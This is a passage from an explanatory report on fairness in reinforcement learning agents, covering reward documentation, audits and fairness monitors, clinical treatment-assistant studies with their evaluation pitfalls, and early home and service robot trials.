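There is little sign that companies or public agencies have adopted the format. The project's website, Reward Reports, lists no operator that uses it and has a call for interns to help develop it. The researchers planned a workshop to produce more examples. Lambert teaches the format in *Deep RL Course documentation* and writes that the burden of documentation "falls on the public" because the companies concerned are largely unregulated. Some operators may keep similar records, but private records would not help Ada.

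### Asking the people affected

Residents can help improve a robot's reward before the robot arrives. If the maker told Ada that the robot earns a point for each completed request, she might ask whether the reward depends on how long she waits. Nashed and colleagues find that designers of sequential decision systems seldom involve everyone with a stake, and they recommend borrowing methods from fields that do, such as human-computer interaction. Rules are probably the best place to start, since Ada can judge "nobody waits more than ten minutes" more easily than a reward weight of 0.77.

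Participation shows what people care about, but not what the agent will learn to do. Ada also cannot speak for a later tenant, or for a neighbour who wasn't invited to take part. Participants need some power over the result as well. For example, the Reward Report template suggests naming a group of affected people who can demand an audit.

### Audits

An independent auditor can look for failures missing from the robot's log. The auditor might make the same request in a loud voice and a soft one, or cross the corridor with and without a walking frame, and compare how the robot responds.

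Such tests are expensive, however. Nashed and colleagues point out that the auditor needs the physical machine (such as a self-driving car), its policy and all the software that connects them. The public may not even know where such agents are used. Simulation is cheaper, and an auditor can use it to estimate, for example, the chance that a given neighbourhood will lose power within a year. But a simulation covers only the harms that someone thought to list. Any audit also describes only the policy on the day of the test, and an agent that keeps learning may soon have a different one.

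### Monitoring fairness while the agent runs

A monitor checks an agent continuously. The one Henzinger and colleagues built needs no access to the agent's policy, so an outside body could run it. In their lending example, the monitor receives each applicant's group and credit score, the bank's decision and whether the borrower repaid. After every event, it gives a range for the current gap between two groups' average credit scores.

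The group averages change while the monitor is measuring them, so the monitor has to correct for those changes. Suppose a group has ten members, and each repaid loan adds one point to a member's score and therefore 0.1 to the group's average. Three applicants with scores of 5, 7 and 6 borrow and repay in turn. The monitor subtracts the change in the average before each application (0, 0.1 and 0.2), leaving 5, 6.9 and 5.8. The mean of these, 5.9, estimates the group's starting average. Adding back 0.2 gives an estimate of 6.1 at the time of the third application, whereas a plain average of the three scores would give 6.0.

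In simulations of lending and of sending inspectors to trouble spots, the monitor tracked the true gap closely and took less than 30 millionths of a second per update on average. It also detected that a lender applying equal opportunity ended up with a less fair distribution of scores than one that only maximised its own reward.

A single home supplies data slowly. On a ten-point scale, the formula requires about 880 events from a group to estimate the group's average to within one point, with 95% confidence in the final range. At 60 requests a week, Ada would take almost 15 weeks to supply them. Pooling data from many homes would be faster but would provide little information about hers.

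The monitor also needs a correct record of every event and an advance figure for how much each one shifts a group's average. Nobody knows how much a missed request lowers Ada's willingness to ask again. If the monitor relies on the robot's log, it will also miss every request that the microphone missed, so a call button with its own record would help.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use sequences of coin tosses to study other limits that apply to any monitor. A monitor can easily track past outcomes by keeping a running average, but it cannot predict the long run without assumptions about how the coin changes. A coin might come up tails a million times and heads ever after, and the monitor could not predict that switch from any number of tails. An agent that keeps learning could change just as abruptly.

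The kind of guarantee also matters. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor is right with a chosen probability at each moment. If that probability is 95% and the monitor reports daily, it could be wrong on about 18 days a year. Cano and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which the monitor has a 95% chance of never being wrong.

They also discuss enforcers, which override decisions to keep fairness within set limits. A simple one for the flat would send the robot to Ada whenever her share of completed requests was half or less. This keeps the shares close to equal as long as she has requests waiting, but it ignores any downsides of the interventions. It also works slowly if it starts late. If only 300 of the first 1,000 completed requests were Ada's, the robot would have to serve her 400 times in a row to bring her share up to half.

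### Whether paperwork changes conduct

Critics can object that documents and consultations do not change the agent's behaviour. Even in the imagined traffic report, officials knew about the diesel vehicles on 1 April and took no corrective action for ten weeks. A company that writes its own report can choose flattering metrics, and it can consult Ada and still release the agent with the same reward.

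Defenders can reply that a report affects conduct when it commits the operator to a response in advance. Suppose the officials had promised in the traffic report to suspend the agent if diesel traffic at the exit fell by a fifth. If the figures presented on 15 May had shown such a fall, the officials would have had to switch the agent off or openly break their promise. A monitor can supply the figure that triggers the response, and an enforcer can carry out some responses automatically.

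The objection therefore holds against reports and consultations that commit nobody to anything, such as a report on Ada's robot that lists her waiting time but sets no limit on it. Whether firmer commitments work in practice is unknown. Nashed and colleagues knew of no rigorous study of the harm that deployed systems of this kind cause, so there is no baseline for measuring improvement. An operator can also abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, so an earlier white paper by Gilbert and colleagues makes certification in each field of use the long-term goal, with the reports as a paper trail for outside agencies.

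## Whether treatment assistants serve patient groups equally

Medicine is the most likely place to find rigorous evidence of how learning agents affect people, because randomised trials are already its standard test of whether something helps or harms them. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 that used reinforcement learning to tailor treatment. The research is concentrated in intensive care, cancer, behavioural health and hormonal disorders such as diabetes, and it has grown sharply since 2020.

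Only a few agents have chosen treatments for real patients in a trial. Much of the other work is offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from records of past decisions. Researchers then use records to estimate how patients would have fared under that policy. These estimates can be badly wrong even when the records cover tens of thousands of people.

### A pain programme that ran on patients

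The clearest case of an agent treating people comes from a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, published by John Piette and colleagues in 2022. The therapy teaches people to cope with pain by changing their habits of thought and activity. It normally takes weekly sessions, and there are too few therapists for everyone who could benefit.

The trial enrolled 278 patients with chronic back pain from two health systems of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and offered all of them a ten-week programme. One group had a 45-minute telephone session with a therapist every week. For the other group, an agent chose each week between a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session and a recorded message from the therapist. Automated daily calls collected these patients' step counts and their reports of how far pain was interfering with their lives. The agent could earn up to half a point for each of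 these two measures, and it lost 0.02 points for a short session and 0.06 for a long one, because therapists' time is scarce.

*Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (Gajane, Newman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a trial that compared patients whose care an agent personalised with patients who saw a therapist every week. After three months, the agent's patients had improved no less than the others in pain-related disability, the trial's main measure, with less than half the therapist time. After six months, 37% of the agent's patients had a meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the others. For pain intensity, the figures were 29% and 17%.

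These figures combine men and women. To compare the sexes, Gajane and colleagues used data from the 168 patients in the agent's group to test how a standard learning program would have served them. Women made up 12.5% of these patients, or about 21 people.

The program, LinUCB, is a contextual bandit, a simple kind of agent that learns only from the reward that directly follows each choice. It predicts the reward of each option as a weighted sum of the patient's answers. It then picks the option whose reward could plausibly be the highest, so it sometimes tries options it knows little about. Gajane and colleagues varied which of eight items of information the program received and ran each version 100 times over 50,000 patient interactions. The average rewards were:

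| Information the program received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All eight items | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| All except both questions on pain interference | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| All except the first question on interference | 0.439 | 0.427 |
| All except the second question on interference | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| All except sleep quality and sleep duration | 0.455 | 0.458 |
| All except whether the patient met the step goal | 0.439 | 0.426 |

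With all eight items, women did slightly better than men. Removing either a question about interference or the step goal reversed the order. Without the two sleep items, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and both sexes had their highest average reward. This version was therefore both the fairest and the most effective, which would have been hard to predict from the list of items.

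The gaps are small, at most 0.018 on a scale of about one point, and Gajane and colleagues say it is unclear whether a patient would notice. Their significance tests compare runs of the program, not patients. In ten weeks, 168 patients can supply at most 1,680 weekly decisions, so the 50,000 interactions must reuse the same patients many times. The tests show that the gap isn't due to chance in a single run, but they can't show that it would appear among other women. Women treated by Veterans Affairs also differ considerably from women treated elsewhere.

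Gajane and colleagues also built a program that learns which information to use. An upper layer picks a set of items and a lower layer picks the treatment. The upper layer's score gives equal weight to the average reward and to how close the results are for the two sexes. Clinicians can supply a first guess about how well each set will do. Between its 5,000th and 10,000th decisions, the program used the best set 73.7% of the time after a fairly accurate guess and 59.2% after a poor one. It eventually settled on the best set in both cases. But 5,000 decisions amount to the full ten weeks of treatment for 500 patients, so a small clinic might treat several years' worth of patients before the program regularly used the fairer set.

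### Changing a patient's group on paper

A second agent, PowerED, has worked with patients in a randomised trial of people at risk of overdose or addiction from opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, it chose whether each patient would get a recorded call of less than 5 minutes, a recorded call of 5 to 10 minutes or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. The comparison group spoke to a counsellor every week. The agent's reward was 7 minus the patient's self-reported weekly score for risky opioid use.

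The agent in the trial had no fairness requirement. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, used the records of its 207 patients to work out how to add one. They explain that such an agent can become unfair by using ethnicity or sex in its choices, either directly or through other information that differs between groups. They cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. An agent that relies on reported pain could then give them fewer live calls, even if it has no record of their ethnicity.

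Their standard is counterfactual fairness, which here means that a patient would have the same probability of getting each treatment if they belonged to a different group. The comparison holds the patient's past treatments fixed but lets everything else the group influences change, including reported pain.

Nobody can observe the same patient in another group, so Wang and colleagues estimate what the records would have contained:

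1. They fit a model that predicts next week's pain scores and reward from this week's scores, the treatment and the patient's group.
2. For the first week, they subtract the average of the patient's own group from the patient's score and add the average of the other group.
3. For each later week, they work out how far the patient was above or below the model's prediction, and add that difference to the prediction for the imagined counterpart.
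4. They give the agent the real and imagined scores side by side, and average the corresponding rewards according to the size of each group.
5. They train a policy on these altered records with an ordinary offline method.

In symbols, the third step is

ŝₜ(z′) = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′)

Here sₜ is the patient's score in week t, aₜ₋₁ is last week's treatment, z is the patient's group, z′ is the other group and μ is the model's prediction. The hat marks an estimate.

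Suppose, with invented numbers, that average pain in the first week is 5 in group A and 6 in group B. A patient from A who reports 4 has a counterpart in B with a score of 4 − 5 + 6 = 5. A patient from B who reports 5 has a counterpart in A with a score of 4. The agent receives the pair (4, 5) for both patients and must treat them alike. If the model predicts 3.5 for the patient from A in the second week and the patient reports 4, the difference is 0.5. If the model predicts 4.2 for the counterpart, adding that difference gives the counterpart a new score of 4.7. The calculation has to go week by week because a person's group affects this week's pain partly through last week's.

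Wang and colleagues measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the patient's group changed. They also estimated each policy's value, its total discounted reward, in a separate analysis for each characteristic:

| Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity | Value across the four analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the characteristic | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 56.87 to 57.29 |
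| Leaves the characteristic out | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 56.96 to 57.21 |
| Trained on the altered records | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 56.93 to 57.11 |
| Chooses at random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 56.53 to 56.66 |

The policy that used sex would have chosen differently in 61% of cases if the patient's sex had been different. Policies of this type gave more treatment to patients who were younger, better educated, male or not Hispanic. Leaving the characteristic out removed most of the unfairness, and altering the records removed a little more. Altering the records matters most when a group's reports differ strongly from everyone else's. When Wang and colleagues increased these differences in simulations, leaving the characteristic out worked less and less well, while their method of altering the records remained fairer.

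They conclude that the method improves fair access to counsellors without a significant loss of benefit. The table suggests this too, but its values are very close together, and choosing treatments at random scores only about 1% less than the best policy. Fairness may have reduced the benefit so little because, on this estimate, personalising treatment added little to begin with. The estimates also come from a fifth of the patients, about 41 people.

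Choosing treatments at random gets a perfect fairness score, since counterfactual fairness concerns only who gets which treatment, not whether the treatment works. The method also assumes that differences between group averages should not affect care. This is right if patients in group B report less pain than they feel, because the correction makes up for the underreporting. But if they report more pain because they are in more pain, the same correction gives a patient in B who reports 5 the care of someone in A who reports 4. The pain scores alone can't show which is the case.

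Because the definition holds past treatments fixed, it also does not require the agent to correct earlier unfairness. If the agent gave Hispanic patients too few live calls in the first six weeks, it need not make up for them in the last six. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter version that would require it to do so, but that version would reduce value further.

### A reduction that nobody has observed

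Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for teams that help patients with medical and social problems. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent advising such teams reduced the share of patients who had an emergency visit or hospital stay from 58% to 46%. It also reports that the gap between the sexes fell from 5.3% to 3.8% and the gap between races and ethnicities from 8.9% to 5.6%.

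These figures are estimates from records, and no team followed the agent's advice. Basu and colleagues trained the agent on the histories of patients in Virginia and Washington, where 3,175 people had been in such programmes. They trained a second network to predict what happens to a patient after each kind of help, and used it to simulate the agent's choices for 318 patients whose records they had set aside. The 12 points are the difference between the simulated and ordinary care results, with an uncertainty range of 2.2 to 21.8.

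The agent's advice also differed from what the teams had done. It recommended help with substance use in 26% of cases, while the teams had chosen this in fewer than 0.1%. The second network therefore had almost no examples to learn the effect of this help from, yet the estimated benefit depends partly on that effect. The agent recommended mental health support less often than the teams had (4% of cases compared with 34%), and food assistance less often too (1% compared with 9%).

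The fairness figures are weaker still. Judging by the make-up of the whole group, the 318 test patients would have included about 16 Hispanic and 3 Asian people, while more than two thirds fell under "other or multiple races". The remaining gap of 5.6% is also above the 5% that Basu and colleagues had set as acceptable. A second type of statistical adjustment gave 11.2 points, which they took as a sign that unrecorded factors were unlikely to have distorted the result much. But both calculations use the same recorded information, so their agreement is little evidence about what the records leave out. They acknowledge that a randomised trial would give stronger evidence.

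### How to test a policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of a new policy from decisions made under an old one. One common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose doctors gave a drug to one third of the patients in a certain condition, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each patient who got the drug then counts three times, and the others are left out.

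The weights multiply over time. Of 900 patients who stay in that condition, about 300 will have had the drug on the first day, 100 on both of the first two days and fewer than 4 on all of the first five. An estimate for a five-day policy would depend on those few people rather than on all 900. Researchers measure this problem by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give a similarly reliable estimate.

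In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to learn when to give loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body. They used the records of patients who needed oxygen at a Michigan hospital, covering 36,570 hospital stays. They trained the program on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

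Lee and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 60 types. In 36 of these, the drug seemed to make little difference, so the policy left the decision to the doctor. In 22, it recommended what most doctors already did. It went against the majority in only two, where it always recommended the drug and doctors gave it about a third of the time. Staying close to doctors' usual practice kept the effective sample size at 3,168, nearly half the actual sample size. When they removed the rule about leaving decisions to doctors, no policy had an effective sample size of even 10% of the actual one, so they could not test any of them reliably.

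The policy would have lowered deaths from an estimated 6.2% to 5.7%, though the margin of error just includes no change. Among patients who passed through either of the two disputed conditions, the estimated death rate would have fallen from 3.8% to 2.2%. Lee and colleagues treat the result as a reason to run a prospective study. Even with 243 recorded features and a clinician's advice, they could not rule out that something missing from the records had influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

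### Why treatment can look harmful

Such an influence is called confounding. In medicine it usually arises because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who also die more often. The records therefore link treatment with death even when the treatment saves lives.

Suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones. A drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% for the severely ill and from 10% to 5% for the mildly ill. Doctors give it to 90 of the severely ill and 10 of the mildly ill. On average, 36.5 of the 100 treated patients will die, compared with 14 of the 100 untreated ones. An agent that can't tell severe from mild illness will learn to withhold the drug from everyone, and 30% of patients will die, compared with 22.5% if it treated everyone.

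This can lead to unfairness between groups even when the disease and the drug are the same for both. Suppose the same numbers hold for men and for women, but the test that reveals severity is usually missing from women's records. Men's records show that the drug helps at both levels of severity, so the agent treats all the men. Among patients without a test result, the drug appears to raise the risk of death, so the agent withholds it from them. As a result, 22.5% of men and 30% of women die. Gajane and colleagues name uneven gaps in patients' data as a risk that their pain study did not examine.

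Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has been the main test case for treatment assistants. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a policy that learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. They estimated, using weighted importance sampling, that it would improve survival. Critics have since questioned both the method and the conclusion. Rhee (2026) recounts in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* that in 2019 Gottesman and colleagues listed seven common errors in evaluating such systems, including poorly chosen estimation methods and too little analysis of confounding. Later audits examined whether the reported gains reflected any benefit from treatment at all.

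Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found a bias toward less treatment in their own policy. They trained it on 21,189 intensive-care stays to choose among 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose every four hours. To make learning manageable, they grouped patients' conditions into 200 types. When a type included both very sick and less sick patients, the less sick ones had received less treatment and survived more often, so the policy recommended less treatment for everyone in that type.

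The problem shrank when a statistical technique for forming the patient types gave more weight to the measurements most closely linked with treatment, diagnosis and survival. Patients of the same type were then more alike in how ill they were and what doctors gave them, but some mixing remained. Even after this correction, the policy's fluid doses were closer to a policy of minimal treatment than to the doctors' choices, though it gave the largest volumes to patients in septic shock more often than doctors did. It also rated the doctors' choices as clearly inferior 69.9% of the time.

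One of their results gives reason to doubt the whole scale of values. The estimated value of what doctors did was not significantly different from that of giving no vasopressors and hardly any fluid. It seems far more likely that the calculation misses much of what doctors take into account than that intensive care for sepsis achieves almost nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor with better information than the agent may get better results despite a lower estimated value.

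### A gain that disappeared

Rhee's study shows that a much larger set of records does not remove the problem. It analyses 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018, drawn from a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 hospitals. The policy chose among six drug combinations to prevent further clots, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

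Importance sampling was useless here because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the real one. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which uses the records to estimate the value of each situation under the new policy, one decision at a time. The policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0069 points. With an extra penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the advantage rose to 0.0101, a result that would very rarely occur by chance.

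It also passed a common check for confounding, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value was about 18, which would normally be reassuring.

The problem came from the reward, which was based on a patient's raw disability score after three months. That score depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival, and the information available at the start predicted about 70% of its variation. Rhee therefore replaced the raw score with the difference between actual and predicted disability. For example, the original reward rated a patient who arrived gravely ill and recovered to a 3 as a worse result than one who had a slight stroke and ended at 1. With the corrected reward, the first patient counts as a success if the prediction was 4, and the second counts as neutral if the prediction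 was 1.

With this correction, the advantage shrank to 0.0033. When Rhee also corrected the penalty for early worsening, it fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the outcome was disability after one year, an apparent gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004. The correction may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% of it by Rhee's cautious estimate, so the study does not prove the policy useless. But even the uncorrected advantage of 0.0101 would equal only about a sixteenth of one step on the disability scale.

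Some published studies claim improvements of 10 to 32% over doctors. Rhee found that a cruder method, which reads off the values the agent learned in training, gave estimates 5 to 131 times as high as fitted Q-evaluation did on these data. A claim that one group of patients would benefit more than another is subject to all these errors and is based on fewer patients.

### Differences in doctors' own care

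Records can also reveal how doctors treat different groups, and an agent trained on those records may learn the same habits. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a separate policy from each group's care. For example, a network learns to predict what doctors do for men with sepsis. The researchers then compare its predictions from women's records with the treatment those women received. If the network predicts a higher dose than a woman got, doctors would probably have given more to a man with the same recorded condition.

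Jeong and colleagues prepared two datasets, one of 9,306 intensive-care stays and one of 54,594 patients from 12 affiliated hospitals in New England. Their simplest network predicted doctors' dose choices fairly well. In plots of average treatment over time, women generally received less vasopressor than men, while fluid volumes were similar for most of the period. Treatment patterns also differed by race.

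Jeong and colleagues have so far presented a method and plots that only suggest bias. The plots show raw averages, which would also differ if the men were sicker, and the numerical comparison between predicted and actual treatment is left for later work. Even that comparison could not fully separate bias from confounding, because doctors may respond to something at the bedside that the records omit. It would still be useful, because a hospital could investigate any unexplained gap in doses before training an agent that would reproduce the gap by imitating its doctors.

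### Equal treatment and equal results

Even if a hospital closes that gap and gives men and women in the same condition the same doses, the two groups may not recover equally well. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of fairness. Action fairness requires that people who are alike in all other recorded respects have the same chance of each treatment, whatever their group. Outcome fairness requires that they can expect the same benefit. The distinction applies directly to medicine, but the results are not evidence about it, because the method was tested on car insurance and a training programme for entrepreneurs.

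The studies of the two patient programmes measured different things, so an agent could pass either test and fail the other. Gajane and colleagues compared outcomes, in this case the rewards of women and men, while Wang and colleagues compared actions, meaning the treatments that a patient would get in different groups.

Bian and colleagues proved when a policy can satisfy both demands. With two groups and two treatments, a policy can do so only if neither group does better than the other under both treatments. Suppose men gain 4 points from a recorded call and 6 from a live one, while women gain 3 and 8. If everyone has a one in three chance of a live call, men and women both gain 4.67 points on average. Apart from trivial exceptions, no other policy satisfies both demands. But this policy is unattractive, because if everyone got a live call, men would gain 6 points and women 8.

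If women instead gain 3 points from a recorded call and 5 from a live one, equal treatment always leaves them a point behind men. Equal results are still possible if every woman gets a live call and only half of the men do, since both sexes can then expect to gain 5 points. A clinic with too few counsellors may have to choose between these policies, and it cannot determine from more data whether it owes its patients equal treatment or equal results.

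When the two demands conflict, Bian and colleagues' method first finds the policies that cannot be made fairer in one sense without becoming less fair in the other, then picks the one with the highest value. Like a penalty on the gap between groups, this can leave both groups worse off.

### What a trial would need

A prospective trial could settle how an agent affects different patient groups. Such a trial assigns patients at random to the agent or to ordinary care and then follows them, so the severity of their illness doesn't affect which care they get. But it has to be large enough to compare the groups, and existing trials are far too small for that.

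In the pain programme, the agent treated about 21 women and 147 men. With an improvement rate of around 37%, the margin of error on a difference between the sexes would be about 22 percentage points either way. The agent's advantage over weekly therapy was 18 points, so even if women got none of that advantage, the trial might not have detected the difference.

Suppose the agent raises the rate of improvement from 19% to 37% for men, but only from 19% to 27% for women. By a standard calculation, a trial in which half the patients were women would need about 2,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in benefit at the usual 5% significance level. If only one in eight were women, as in the Veterans Affairs data, it would need about 5,100. Researchers therefore need far fewer patients if they recruit equal numbers from the groups they want to compare, even if the clinic's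 usual patients are mostly men. Comparing older Hispanic women with younger ones would take many more people, and probably several trials using the same measures.

The trial should also measure an outcome other than the agent's own reward. PowerED's reward depends on patients' reports of their opioid use, so a group that under-reports would seem to be doing well. Overdoses and hospital admissions would be harder to misreport, but they are rarer, so a trial that measured them would need to be even larger.

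If the agent learns during the trial, when patients join also affects the comparison between groups. Patients' results in the pain programme improved as the agent gained experience, so a group that mostly joined early would have worse results than one that mostly joined late, even if the agent treated everyone alike on any given day. Researchers can deal with this by enrolling the groups at the same pace.

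Even a trial too small to compare groups produces better records for testing new treatment policies than ordinary care does. Wang and colleagues point out that PowerED's agent chose treatments using only information in its data, so no doctor's unrecorded impression could have influenced who got a live call. Researchers who test a new policy on those records still need enough patients who received each treatment, but they avoid the hidden confounding that affects the sepsis and stroke studies.

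## Whether household and service robots treat people fairly

Few household robots work in real homes yet, so most research on whether robots treat people fairly comes from simulations, games and laboratories. The robots already in homes are also poor evidence about learning agents, because people still steer some of them remotely.

### Home robots in late 2026

The start-up Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that Tau usually sends two robots to each job and that a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI.

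Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review reporter's test of Tau's robot cleaning service. By November, a weekly cleaning with two robots cost $60 and a single visit $100, and Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. On the reporter's first booking, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Tau said this happened because heat had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau's cofounder said the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. For jobs such as making beds, a pilot performs the movements and the robot copies them.

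Figure, another Californian company, has tested a humanoid that works without a pilot. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put the robot to work in them without any new training. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold a towel or make a bed. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese report on the test, the robot had trained on these chores elsewhere but never in these homes, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole job without a safety intervention by a person.

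The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version not first trained on Figure's huge collection of recorded human behaviour succeeded in 9%. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) calls this progress but says a substantial gap remains before robots can do housework dependably.

Neither company's results show how a learning agent would divide its help between Ada and Ben. If a Tau robot neglected Ada, the pilot might be to blame. Figure's test scored chores rather than service to people, and a single average can hide large differences between homes. If each home had 14 trials, a robot would also average 56% by succeeding in 80% of trials in 20 homes and 9% in the other ten, which might all be small, crowded flats.

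People like Ada may still be among the first users. 苏 (2026) reports in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* that the industry expects robots to enter ordinary homes in three to five years, starting with those that patrol, fetch things, tidy up or give older people non-medical help.

### Where unequal treatment comes from

*Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) traces unfair behaviour to the data, the learned model, the robot's deployment and the society around it.

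Robots can work less well for people who rarely appear in their training data. Suppose a maker trains a robot on recordings from 100 homes, and somebody uses a walking frame in only two of them. Raising the success rate by one percentage point in the other 98 homes improves the average as much as raising it by 49 points in those two, so training that maximizes the average will tend to neglect the two. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, to help build its training data. However, one landlord's tenants may not include many people who use walking frames.

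A robot that learns by imitating recordings of carers may also copy their habits. If the carers often ask a younger relative what an older person wants, the robot may ask the relative, too, when it needs to know what the older person would like for lunch.

A learned model can also infer a personal trait that was not in the data it was given. Londoño and colleagues point out that a robot trained on the paths people walk may encode their sex, even if a person could not tell men from women by looking at the same paths. Ada's robot could learn from her slow walk alone that her requests take longer, and so give them a lower value.

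Some problems become apparent only when the robot is in use. Engineers find it hard to tell why a neural network chose a particular action. If the robot keeps stopping short of Ada's door, the cause could be her frame, the dim corridor or the pattern of the carpet, and each would need a different fix.

Social conditions shape what people take for granted, and those assumptions influence how robots treat people. A designer who assumes that women manage the laundry might have the robot ask Ada, rather than Ben, where Ben's shirts go.

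Londoño and colleagues stress that these sources overlap, so one remedy may reduce several biases at once.

In a widely reported 2022 experiment, Andrew Hundt and colleagues gave a simulated robot blocks with photographs of faces on them and told it, for example, to pack the criminal into a box. The robot picked Black men about 10% more often than White men. A photograph can't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have picked nobody. The robot did not learn by reinforcement learning. Its software relied on a model trained on images and captions from the internet. Reinforcement learning agents may also use such models, so the bias is a concern for them too, but the experiment did not test learning from reward.

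### Moving around people

A home robot often drives past people, so unequal treatment can put some of them at greater physical risk. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Claure, 2024) cites research showing that the vision systems of self-driving cars can fail to recognise people with darker skin. A home robot with the same weakness would brake late for some of them.

In 2021, Juana Valeria Hurtado and colleagues proposed a remedy for biased robot navigation. *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a cycle of learning and relearning. The robot first learns to navigate while taking account of social context, such as how much space people want and whether two of them are talking. A separate check then detects any biased decisions, and the robot trains again to correct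 them.

Suppose the robot learned in an office and passes everyone at 60 centimetres. Ben hardly notices, but Ada can't step aside quickly and stops walking whenever the robot comes near. Comparing how often people stop would reveal the problem, and relearning could then give her more room, but comparing only passing distances would show no difference. The result depends on which differences the designers measure. Hurtado and colleagues presented a framework with case studies, so they give no figure for how much relearning would improve a working robot.

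Designers can also make a robot unfair by programming it to treat groups differently. Londoño and colleagues mention a navigation system deliberately designed to behave differently towards men and women, and later work on the social implications. Ada needs more room because of her frame, and a robot that gave extra room to all women would misjudge both her and Ben's sister.

### A robot waiter in simulation

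Zhu and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent directly. In their simulated restaurant, customers ask for service one at a time, and the robot can walk or respond. At each step, it receives its distance from the customer, the time, and the customer's race, sex, age, disability and skin colour. They define four kinds of bad service:

| Issue | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Willingness | Does not respond |
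| Quality | Responds from less than 1 metre or more than 1.5 metres away |
| Priority | Takes more than 200 time steps to respond |
| Risk | Comes within half a metre of the customer at any point |

For each kind, the score is the difference between a group's chance of bad service and everyone else's:

d(g) = |P(bad service | customer in g) − P(bad service | customer not in g)|

For instance, if the robot ignores 6% of older customers and 2% of the others, the willingness score for older customers is 0.04. Zhu and colleagues average each score over the groups, so the robot has four numbers in the end. The best value for each is zero.

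Zhu and colleagues also wanted the robot to recognise bias roughly as people do, without a separate limit for each score. They asked 24 volunteers about the robot's behaviour in several scenes, and about 36% thought it responded badly to Black customers. The researchers simulated 1,000 examples from the answers and used them to train a detector. The detector first uses principal component analysis to compress the four scores into three numbers that keep most of the variation. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, then estimates from those numbers whether people would call the behaviour biased.

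The reward adds up how close each score is to perfect:

R = (1 − willingness) + (1 − quality) + (1 − priority) + (1 − risk)

With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the reward is 3.6. If the detector classifies the behaviour as biased, the robot receives only half of that, 1.8. Zhu and colleagues trained robots with and without the detector, using PPO and an older algorithm called REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when a high return follows them. The scores in the final test were:

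| Training | Willingness | Quality | Priority | Risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without detector | 0.029 | 0.209 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| PPO with detector | 0.015 | 0.181 | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| REINFORCE without detector | 0.076 | 0.172 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| REINFORCE with detector | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.082 |

With PPO, all four scores improved. With REINFORCE, the risk score nearly doubled, rising by 0.068, but the other three scores fell by a total of 0.158, so the average still improved by about a fifth. The robot became more even in answering customers but less even in how often it came dangerously close to them.

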